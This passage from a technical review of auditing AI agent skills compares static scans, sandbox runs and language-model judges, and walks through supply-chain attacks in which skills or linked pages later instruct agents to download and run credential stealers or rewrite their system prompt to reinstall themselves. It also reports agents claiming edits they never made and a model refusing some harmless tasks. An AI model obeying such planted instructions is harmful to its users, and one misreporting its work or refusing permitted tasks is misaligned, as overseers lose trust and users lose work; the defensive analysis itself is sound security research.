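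Canale reduced the losses by fixing in advance which alerts the model could dismiss. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts. In one set of three simulations, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it was left to judge, but in three new simulations it dismissed four. Similarly, an auditor of skills could let the model clear only flagged skills with low filter scores and fully readable files, and run every other flagged skill regardless of the model's output.

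## Weighing static and runtime evidence together

A static filter selects which tools to run and clears the rest without any runtime evidence. An auditor can instead run both checks on every tool, so that none skips the sandbox, and have a final stage judge all the evidence together. The final stage can also dismiss an alarm if the other evidence explains it. This is not possible under a rule that flags every tool that fails either check.

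Suppose a static scan finds that calendar-export opens a private key, and a sandbox records a connection to an undocumented address. Either finding alone could be innocent, since many tools use a key to log in and many services have more than one server, but together they suggest theft. If the sandbox instead recorded the script using the key only to log in to the documented service, the final stage could drop the static alarm.

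### Three layers of evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues built such a framework, with a static layer, a sandbox and a group of language-model agents that reach the verdict.

For the static layer, the researchers started with 115,209 general-purpose malware rules, removed duplicates and unusable ones, and rated each of the remaining 58,674 as low, medium or high severity. The number of alerts barely separates malicious skills from benign ones, so this layer passes on each finding with its severity and origin instead of adding the findings up.

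In the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill once, for up to 300 seconds. The agent is told to treat every file in the skill as untrusted and to take only safe, local steps, such as setup checks, dry runs and tests with dummy data. If the skill includes an unsafe step, such as sending out credentials or running unknown code from the internet, the agent skips it and records the instruction and its reason for skipping it. Monitoring software records system calls, network traffic and file changes.

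The agent's own words can be misleading evidence. If it writes that it refused to upload credentials, a search for suspicious phrases will match that statement even if the skill never told it to upload them. The framework therefore checks the skill's files for the instruction and gives the agent's remark little weight if it finds none.

*RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks, illustrates why a judge needs execution records as well as the agent's account. Agents sometimes reported edits they had never made. A language model judging whether tasks were done agreed with human verdicts in 31.7% of cases when it saw only the agent's final output, and in 81.5% when it also had records of the execution.

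In the third layer, a planner reads the evidence and assigns questions to a fixed set of worker agents, which can also search a database of known attacks and security guidance. An evaluator weighs their answers and gives a verdict that cites the skill's files or the execution records. If the evidence is still unclear after three rounds, the case goes to a person. The planner and evaluator use a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, and the workers use one with 8 billion.

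### The runtime score

Fixed rules also summarise the runtime evidence as a score from 0 to 100. They match patterns such as a download followed by execution, or the upload of a private file. A pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity, and a multiplier adjusts the points for the quality of the evidence. The last column applies the multipliers and limits to a medium-severity pattern.

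| Evidence for the pattern | Multiplier | Limit | Medium-severity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks with no source in the skill's files | 0.45 | At most 25 | 25 |
| Weak supporting evidence, not seen at runtime | 0.50 | At most 25 | 25 |
| Intent without a sufficient source | 0.55 | At most 30 | 30 |
| Intent with a concrete source in the skill | 0.70 | None | 49 |
| Dangerous action with a source, blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 | 85 |
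| Action observed during the run | 1.00 | None | 70 |
| Observed action with several independent traces | 1.15 | None | 80.5 |

The lower limit changes nothing for a high-severity action, because the multiplier for blocked actions already gives 85. But a medium-severity action in that row would, oddly, score higher if blocked than if carried out.

The detector then combines the adjusted signals. If *e*ₘₐₓ is the strongest signal, the score is

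S = min(100, *e*ₘₐₓ + 0.1 × (sum of the other signals) + *B*)

The bonus *B* is 0, 5, 10 or 15, depending on how many independent groups of evidence support the finding. There is no bonus if the sandbox has directly observed malicious behaviour. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious.

Suppose the agent finds three suspicious patterns in calendar-export's files without executing any of them. One is of high severity, one medium and one low, and all three have a concrete source. The multiplier of 0.70 turns 100, 70 and 40 points into signals of 70, 49 and 28. With an assumed bonus of 5, the score is

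70 + 0.1 × (49 + 28) + 5 = 82.7

An average of the three signals would be 49, so the weaker findings would dilute the strongest one. A plain sum would be 147, and a skill with many trivial findings could reach 100. With a weight of 0.1, weak signals add up slowly, and at least five signals of 25 would be needed to reach the threshold without a bonus.

The framework reports a skill as malware if its score passes 35, but a score below 35 does not clear the skill, because the language models can still classify it as malicious. For example, the skill evm-blockchain-monitor contained one command that sent data to a bare numerical address and another that downloaded an archive and ran its installer. It scored 100, so the framework reported it as malware. Truong-Le and colleagues present the score as a heuristic, not a probability, and did not test how other multipliers or limits would change the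 results.

### What each kind of evidence added

To measure the value of each kind of evidence, the researchers ran the final stage four times on the same 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 benign. They kept the models the same and changed only the evidence.

They compared the results by *F1*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

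| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Content and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Content and both | 68 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference, removing about three-quarters of the false alarms and raising the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 63. Static findings made results worse when added alone, but they appeared to help slightly once the models also had runtime evidence.

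F1 depends on precision, which depends on how common malicious skills are in the test. In the hypothetical marketplace with 20 malicious tools among 1,000, the full framework would catch 17 and raise about 82 false alarms. Its precision would be 17%, and its F1 would fall from 0.89 to 0.29 even though it judged each tool just as well.

### Why static findings lowered recall

With static findings added, the models flagged 31 skills instead of 75. Truong-Le and colleagues call the result conservative but don't establish its cause.

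One likely reason is that the findings were not very informative. The rules produced similar alerts on malicious and benign skills, and the evaluator works on the principle that a sensitive operation doesn't prove malicious intent. A model that follows this principle may treat a static alert as a suspicion that needs confirmation. In one report from the full framework, a model described a static finding of data theft as unconfirmed and needing further investigation. When the models have only static findings, they have no runtime record to confirm them.

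The static findings may also have narrowed the search. The median time for the final stage fell from 320 seconds with content alone to 95 seconds with static findings. A model with a list of suspicious lines might explain each one away and stop before it reaches a harmful instruction that no rule had matched. Liu and Gao (2026) saw a similar effect in *Trusting the Tool*, where a language model looked for security flaws in 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help, but only 5 or 6 with a checklist from a static analyser, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list. A shorter search is not harmful in itself, though. In Truong-Le and colleagues' experiment, runtime evidence shortened the investigation just as much, and recall rose.

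A third possibility is that the models had too little sense of which operations were out of place. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a static auditor for small language models that first works out which capabilities a skill's stated purpose requires. On 2,863 malicious and 1,643 benign skills, it had 97% precision and 96% recall. Without that first step, precision rose to 99.6% but recall fell to 29%, much like Truong-Le and colleagues' result with static findings alone. The parallel is loose, because Truong-Le and colleagues' models could read the skill's purpose in SKILL.md. Recall also fell to 33% when Ou and colleagues kept the purpose but removed the extraction of security findings, so small models may simply favour a benign verdict when some of the information is missing.

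### When a clean result misleads the judge

A final stage receives both reassuring results and alarms, and language models appear to check the two differently. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave models true and false notes about C and C++ functions. Some false notes described a missing safety check as present (false assurances), and others described an existing check as missing (false alarms). False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for the model deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four others. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations.

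The answers suggest that this happened because deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. After a false alarm, it usually looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and disputed the note. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms, so it could find both kinds of error.

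In an audit of agent tools, "no suspicious code found" and "no malicious behaviour observed" can each be true and still misleading. When Huang and colleagues tested MCP servers, the static check gave a server that executed arbitrary code a risk score of 0.0 because it could not parse JavaScript. A final stage that treated this score as evidence of safety would be more likely to misjudge the server than one with no static result.

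Auditors should therefore report each result with its coverage, such as which files the scanner parsed and which operations the sandbox reached. Zhao and colleagues do this for runtime results on skills, counting a run as inconclusive if it never reaches the suspicious operation. Checking each claim separately may also help. In Liu and Gao's final test, one model call checked the notes against the code, and a second judged the function with the refuted notes marked. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Nobody has tested the method on agent skills, where the code may be unreadable and the claim may concern a run that the model cannot repeat.

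### How strong the result is

The full framework caught five more malicious skills than the version with runtime evidence alone, and it missed none that the runtime-only version caught. If static findings made no real difference, each of the five changed verdicts would be equally likely to favour either version. Under an exact sign test, the chance that all five would favour the same version is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. This is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the benefit of adding static findings to runtime evidence is plausible but unproven.

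The drop in false alarms, from 21 without runtime evidence to 5 with it, is better supported than the rise in recall from 54 to 63 skills. Even if the two sets of false alarms had no skills in common, the same test would give a probability below 0.01. The strength of the recall result depends on how many skills both versions caught.

The sample also limits the precision of the headline figures. Catching 68 of 80 malicious skills gives a recall of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 91%. Five false alarms in 60 benign skills give a rate of 8%, with an interval of about 4% to 18%. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of skills. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox once, reused the record, and did not repeat the final stage. Yang and colleagues found that some model-based scanners changed their verdict between runs on more than half of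 the skills they tested, so five changed verdicts could also be ordinary variation in the models.

The experiment may also overstate how much running a skill contributes. The sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the skill's files, decides what looks unsafe and explains why. The runtime evidence therefore includes a second assessment of the text, from a different and probably stronger model. A fairer comparison would have had Claude read each skill without running it, then passed its notes to the same final stage.

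Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from *MalSkillBench*. Most skills in that benchmark are generated attacks, which it included only after a sandbox run, or a model's reading of that run, confirmed the intended behaviour. It discarded about 14% of the candidates. Skills that showed the intended behaviour in one sandbox are likely to show it in another, which favours runtime evidence. The researchers kept exact duplicates out of the test set, but it could still contain variants of attacks found among the 560 skills they used to develop the detection patterns.

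None of the skills came from an author who knew the framework and tried to evade it. An attacker could target any of the layers, for example by writing a plausible justification for the evaluator to read. The comparison with Cisco's scanner also involved different models. Cisco's scanner caught as many malicious skills with eight times as many false alarms, but it used the 8-billion-parameter model that serves only as a worker in the full framework.

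It is also unclear whether weighing the evidence works better than a simpler rule. An auditor who flagged every skill that the models flagged with either static or runtime evidence would have caught at least 63 of the 80 malicious skills, and possibly all of them, with 5 to 8 false alarms. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their framework with simpler ways of combining the same evidence.

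### The research-lookup false alarm

All five of the full framework's false alarms also occurred with runtime evidence alone, so static findings neither added nor corrected any. Truong-Le and colleagues examined one in detail, a skill called research-lookup that queries online services for research information. Its documentation includes a vendor's standard installation command, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. Its code reads an access key and sends it to the service that needs it.

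The runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. Two weak signals at the limit of 25 would produce exactly this score. But the final stage reported malware with a score of 92, on the basis of findings that contradicted one another:

| Finding in the report | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| No runtime evidence of malware | 100% |
| The installation command is a benign setup step | 100% |
| The skill downloads and executes remote code | 92% |
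| The skill sends access keys to external servers | 90% |
| The static finding of data theft is unconfirmed | 40% |

The second and third findings concern the same installation command. The fourth is the mistake that static scanners make with clawcall, which sends a key to the company that issued it. The framework made this mistake, which is typical of a keyword rule, even though it had the skill's purpose, files and a record of its run.

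The citations at least make the error easy to find. A reviewer can open the cited lines, see that the key goes to its own service and overrule the verdict. An auditor could also have the system compare findings about the same line and send contradictions to a person. The framework can already pass unresolved cases to human reviewers, but it did not do so for this skill or any other in the test.

The installation command still carries some risk because the downloaded script could change. That justifies warning users or pinning the script to a specific version, but readers couldn't infer either recommendation from a verdict of "malware".

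### The cost of judging every tool

With both kinds of evidence, the final stage took a median of 109 seconds and an average of 156 seconds per skill. One skill in twenty took more than seven minutes. These times exclude the static scan and the sandbox run, which Truong-Le and colleagues did not time separately. The sandbox can run for up to 300 seconds, which could bring the average total to more than seven and a half minutes per skill.

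Processing 100,000 skills one at a time on the researchers' cluster of eight graphics processors would take about 180 days for the final stage, and the sandbox runs could take up to another 347 days. For a company approving 200 tools for its staff, both stages would take at most about 25 hours in total. Judging both kinds of evidence together for every tool is therefore realistic for a short list, but a large marketplace would need many machines or a filter.

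A marketplace can also combine the two approaches by filtering first and judging the remaining skills on all the evidence. If the filter sent 1.75% of 100,000 skills to the sandbox, the sandbox and final stage would take about nine days. Harmful skills that the filter missed would never reach the sandbox, but for those that did, the final stage could still compare the filter's findings with the sandbox results.

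Koc and colleagues argue against letting a single scanner allow or block a skill, because different scanners detect different things. The final stage also needs each scanner's individual findings. If a marketplace reduced the results of VirusTotal and SkillSpector to "flagged", the final stage could no longer distinguish known malware from a skill with broad permissions.

### Blocking unsafe actions or running them on decoys

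Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox agent skips unsafe actions, while SkillDetonate, Ji and colleagues' sandbox, lets them run with markers in place of real secrets. The choice affects what the auditor can learn and what can go wrong during the test.

Blocking is safer for everyone outside the sandbox, because a skill cannot attack other machines with code that the agent never downloads. SkillDetonate lets skills connect directly to the internet, so an auditor using it has to keep any malware from doing harm elsewhere. Decoys protect the user's secrets, but they don't stop a program from sending spam or attacking a website.

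Blocking also lets an auditor use a cautious agent's refusals as evidence. SkillDetonate reports nothing when an agent declines a harmful instruction. Truong-Le and colleagues' framework would count the same refusal as evidence if it could trace the instruction to the skill's files. If the agent reads calendar-export's script on the 12th of the month and notes the code that sends the key, the auditor learns that the script can steal the key even though the date trigger has not fired.

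The drawback is that the run stops before it produces the most useful evidence. If the agent declines to download an "update" for calendar-export, the auditor never sees whether the update steals the key or fixes a bug. A malicious download and an official installer leave much the same record, a command that the agent refused to run. With decoys, the auditor can let the installer run and see whether a marker leaves the machine. For research-lookup, this could have shown what the installation script did, although the auditor would still have to decide whether the service was allowed to receive the access key.

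The record also depends on what the agent considers unsafe. In Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox, the agent's instructions determine which steps it attempts. If one script both exports the calendar and steals the key, the agent can run or skip the whole script, but it can't easily run only the export. If it misses the theft and runs the script, the auditor has to rely on the system calls and network traffic. If it skips the script, the auditor learns nothing about the export.

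A warned agent is also a poor stand-in for a user's agent. The sandbox instructions describe the skill as untrusted, but Chen and colleagues note that current software gives a skill's instructions the same authority as the user's messages. A refusal in the sandbox is therefore evidence about the skill's contents, but it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would refuse.

An auditor could use both methods in turn. The first run would block and list the dangerous steps, and would preserve evidence of instructions that the agent declined to follow. The second would let selected steps proceed with decoys, on a network that confines any attack, and could show where the data went. This would roughly double the sandbox time, and neither team has tested the combination.

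## Keeping an audit valid after installation

An audit describes a tool as it was when the auditor checked it. Users run the tool days or months later, by which time its files, the web pages it relies on, or the other tools on the machine may have changed. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Better detection during an audit cannot catch malicious content that is added afterward. Suppose calendar-export links to a setup page that is harmless on the day of the audit. A scanner that follows the link correctly finds nothing wrong, and a sandbox correctly records an ordinary export. If the page's owner later adds an instruction to upload the user's private key, agents will follow it. Forcing the script through every branch can expose a date trigger, but it would not have exposed this instruction, because the instruction was never in the tool.

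### The AIR experiment

In June 2026, AIR demonstrated the problem with the harmless fake skill that passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The skill, called brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) describes the steps:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a public collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's marks of approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
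2. The skill had no setup instructions of its own. It directed the agent to documentation at an address that AIR controlled, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.
3. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

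AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims. AIR counted the agents from the addresses its own script sent back, and it has a commercial interest in the result because its product is a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

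The skill's marketplace listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs since 2 May. This supports the claim of wide distribution, but an install doesn't show that an agent later followed the changed page. If all 26,000 agents came from those installs, about 95% of the installs would have led to a run of the script, a surprisingly high share. Some people may have installed the skill by other routes, so the listing can't confirm or refute the figure of 26,000.

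The method is better supported than the numbers. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, its review and the skill's file on GitHub. The Hacker News notes that others have independently shown that the scanners miss content on outside pages. Anthropic's documentation also warns that a page a skill fetches can change after someone has vetted the skill.

Outside content can turn harmful even if the skill's author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found web addresses that skill authors had used as placeholders redirecting to scams. The redirects were cloaked, so only some visitors got them, and Manifold observed them on macOS. A scanner that opened the same links from another system might have found nothing wrong.

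### Clones that turned malicious

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a real campaign in which the skills' own files changed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's public code under a look-alike name |
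| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs; the skill files match the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the copied project |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a setup guide to the skills, which directs agents to download and run a program that steals credentials |
| 2 August | skills.sh and GitHub remove the skills after Zenity reports them |

An audit of the skill files on 5 July would have correctly passed them. By 11 July, six of the skills had a combined 46,600 installs, and the leading one was eighth on the marketplace's trending list. The total later passed 1.7 million. That figure counts installs across related skills rather than people, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

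A new audit might have missed the harmful command even after 11 July. The main skill files still described legitimate work, and the command was in a guide that agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. In a sandbox where Paperclip was already running, the agent might not have opened the guide or run the command.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. The packages contained the credential stealer itself, while the skills only fetched it, so the difference in time doesn't measure how well each registry checks its contents.

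Zenity sells security for agents, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity's findings also promote its free sandbox service. But the two platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, and a public database of malicious packages lists both Python packages. Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete installed copies, so users have to remove those by hand.

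### Four controls and their costs

The control that takes the least work is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. The auditor records a hash of the whole folder, and the agent software recomputes it before each run and blocks the run if the two differ. The check takes a fraction of a second for a typical skill. A hash recorded on 5 July would have blocked the Paperclip skills of 11 July, but only if it covered every file, because the harmful guide was a new document.

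A hash check also blocks honest updates, including security fixes, until someone audits them. It breaks tools that store settings in their own folder. The user's machine has no code to hash for a remote MCP server. An auditor can record the server's function descriptions, but the operator can change the code without changing the descriptions.

The agent software also has to enforce the check. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini all installed a swapped plugin even though a hash had been recorded, and that only an update to the agent can fix this.

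Auditing a tool again after every change lets users receive updates, but the repeated work takes time. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured language-model audits with eight different models and found average times of 18.5 to 282 seconds per skill. If a company has 50 tools and each changes once a month, the audits take between 15 minutes and four hours of machine time a month. At the same rate of change, a marketplace of 100,000 tools needs between 21 and 326 days of machine time a month, so with the slowest model about 11 audits would have to run in parallel at all times.

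Reviewers' time may be scarcer, because running every tool in such a marketplace through a sandbox would produce roughly 2,000 false alarms every month. Reviewers can save time by reading only what changed between versions. In the Paperclip skills, this would have led them straight to the new guide.

Read-only installation puts a tool in a folder that neither the tool nor the agent can alter. This prevents the tool from rewriting itself and can protect other tools. Zenity (2026) describes a skill that uninstalled Claude's own tool for creating skills and put itself in its place. Another skill directed the agent to change its system prompt (its standing instructions) so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. To prevent this kind of change, the agent's settings must also be read-only. Tools that save their work then need a separate writable folder, and users need extra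 permission to install updates. Read-only files don't help if the user installs a malicious new version.

A marketplace can also ban remote instructions, which tell an agent to fetch outside text and act on it. If the ban covered links to setup documentation, AIR's skill would have failed its first audit, but so would many legitimate skills that send agents to a vendor's current installation guide. Their authors could put a copy of the guide in the skill's folder, where a hash check would detect changes, but the copy would go out of date. A ban is also hard to apply to research skills, because they have to read outside pages and any of those pages could contain an instruction.

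| Control | Skill files change, as with the Paperclip clones | Linked page changes, as in AIR's test |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check before each run | Blocks the new version | Doesn't notice |
| New audit on every change | Examines the new version | Never starts, because no file changed |
| Read-only installation | Blocks changes made on the machine, but not a new version the user installs | Doesn't notice |
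| Ban on remote instructions | Rejects the new version if someone audits it | Rejects the skill before publication |

Regular audits that follow links can cover some of the remaining gap. If an auditor checks every seven days and a page turns harmful at a random time, the harm goes undetected for three and a half days on average. This assumes that the auditor receives the same page as users, which was not certain with the cloaked redirects, and that the page is still harmful when it is checked.

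### Harm from combined tools

Tools can be harmful together even if none of them changes and each would pass an audit alone. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three skills that help a doctor review prescriptions. Each makes a small change that its author could justify, such as making minor alerts less prominent. Together they remove a warning about a severe drug interaction before the doctor sees it. The skills can affect one another because they share the model's context, where the output of one becomes the input of the next.

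An auditor could try to test every combination of tools. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. The table assumes 50 tools and one run per combination, with each run taking SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds.

| Combinations of 50 tools | Number | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 50 | 2 hours |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 2.2 days |
| Triples | 19,600 | 35 days |
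| All sets of two or more | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Billions of years |

Order can matter too, because a skill can only affect those that run after it. Each triple has six possible orders, which raises the testing time from 35 days to about 208. When one of the 50 tools changes, 49 pairs and 1,176 triples need retesting, which takes 52 hours. A marketplace also doesn't know which tools each user will install together.

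SkillProbe, a system by Guo and colleagues, avoids this by matching labels. Each skill's labels list the risky things it can produce, such as confidential data or text from an unchecked source, and the risky things it can do with its input, such as sending it over the network or running it as a command. Nine rules specify which pairings are dangerous. For example, a skill that outputs credentials and one that sends data to outside servers could together leak the credentials. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of skills times the number of rules, so 50 skills need roughly 450.

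Among the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, SkillProbe found 499 with at least one such risk. Guo and colleagues link any two of these that share a type of risk, which produces 75,373 links, and conclude that risks can spread through the whole group. The links are too weak to support that conclusion, because two skills that could both leak data are linked even if neither ever passes anything to the other. The links also don't represent actual attacks. SkillProbe can also miss combinations that its nine rules don't describe.

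Zhu and colleagues did run their combinations. They used language models to alter sets of real ClawHub skills and kept 213 cases in which the altered set caused harm, with an average of 3.25 skills per case. They then tested existing scanners on the original and altered skills.

| Test | Originals passed as safe | Altered skills passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately (five scanners) | 91–97% | 87–94% |
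| Whole set together (three scanners) | 83–88% | 82–83% |

Examining the whole set hardly helped, because the scanners passed altered sets almost as often as the originals. Four systems that monitor agents while they work missed 88.5% of the cases on average. When the researchers undid one change in a set of three, the harm occurred in only 13% to 18% of runs, which confirms that most of the harm depended on the combination.

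The altered sets caused harm in 89.4% of runs across three agent systems and eight models. That figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only cases that worked. They describe their sandbox tests as a stress test, and the results don't measure how often such attacks occur.

The attacks also require one attacker to control several tools on the same machine. Zhu and colleagues consider this realistic because users often install a whole suite from one developer. An auditor can therefore reduce the work by testing only combinations of tools from the same publisher. If the 50 tools come from ten publishers with five each, there are only 100 such pairs and 100 such triples, which take about eight and a half hours to test. This test would miss an attacker who splits the tools between two publisher names, as well as harmful interactions between tools from different honest publishers.

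Asking a language model better questions may also help. Zhu and colleagues had one state what each skill does and under which conditions, work out what the skills would do together, and imagine a situation in which the result would be unsafe. For sets of skills that work as a chain, the share that passed as safe fell by more than 30 percentage points. The improvement was smaller when separate fragments became harmful only in the final output.

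### What agents do with a malicious skill

If a malicious tool gets through the audit, the agent may still refuse to carry out the harmful step. Zhuang and colleagues measured how often agents refuse using AgentTrap, the benchmark on which static scanners missed many of the attacks. Each of its 91 malicious tasks pairs an ordinary request, such as transcribing a recording, with a skill that adds something harmful to the work. Its harmless tasks show whether an agent refuses too often.

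The agents ran in a sandbox, and the researchers defined in advance what would count as a successful attack in each task, such as a hidden recipient in an outgoing email. A task counted as blocked only if the agent reached the harmful step and then refused it or made it safe. The researchers used records of files and network traffic to decide the clear cases and a language model to judge the rest.

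Some models ran twice, once with only a minimal set of functions (a "plain" agent) and once inside a full coding agent.

| Model | Agent | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 43 | 0 | 48 |
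| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain | 75 | 5 | 11 |

"Other outcomes" are runs in which the agent never reached the harmful step, the record showed neither harm nor a refusal, or the evidence was insufficient. They are not successful defences.

Running Sonnet in Claude Code nearly doubled both the number of attacks it blocked and the number that succeeded. Of the attacks that were either blocked or successful, Sonnet blocked 64% as a plain agent and 63% in Claude Code. The coding agent seems to have got further into the tasks without being more cautious. Sonnet was also the only model that refused harmless work, which it did in 5 of the 50 harmless tasks as a plain agent.

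Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet in Claude Code a profile of a developer who dislikes confirmations and security checks. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52. The researchers treat this drop as direct evidence that user settings affect safety, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small could be due to chance.

Agents were best at recognising hidden instructions and worst at recognising attacks that resembled routine setup, such as changing configuration files or connecting a service. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. The attacks are spread roughly evenly across 16 kinds of harm, so the counts don't predict how often users will be harmed.

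### Limits during use

Limits on what the agent can do still apply if the audit is no longer accurate or the agent doesn't notice the attack. If calendar-export may read only the calendar and contact only the calendar service, it can't send the private key to a second address on the last day of the month or any other day. An approved list of network destinations would stop many attacks that send data to an unknown server, and read-only settings would stop a skill from changing the instructions for later sessions. Zhuang and colleagues make a similar argument about file and network restrictions, but they didn't measure how many of their 91 attacks such limits would stop.

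Setting the limits requires judgement. An administrator who approved every address that AIR's skill appeared to need would have approved the one that AIR controlled. A rule against running downloaded programs would have stopped AIR's script but also kept the agent from installing the genuine Stitch software. The administrator could require a person to approve each installation, but that person would need to notice that the address didn't belong to Google.

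The limits also have to cover the agent as a whole. If one skill may read credentials and another may use the network, the agent can carry a secret from the first to the second through its context, even though each skill stays within its own permissions.

Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* presents a commercial system that checks each command, file change and web request against a policy before the agent carries it out. A company can begin by only recording actions, learn what its tools normally do, and then start blocking. This reduces the risk of disrupting legitimate work, but the system doesn't stop attacks during the recording period, and the company learns of them only afterwards. Ory acknowledges that its system can block actions only in agents that support blocking. If the policy service is unreachable, the system lets the action proceed and logs an error. Refusing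 every action during an outage would be safer but would stop all the company's agents from working.

Permissions do little to prevent harm that results entirely from permitted actions. In the prescription example, the skills read the files they are supposed to, then write the summary the doctor asked for. Someone would have to compare the summary with the patient's records to notice the missing warning.
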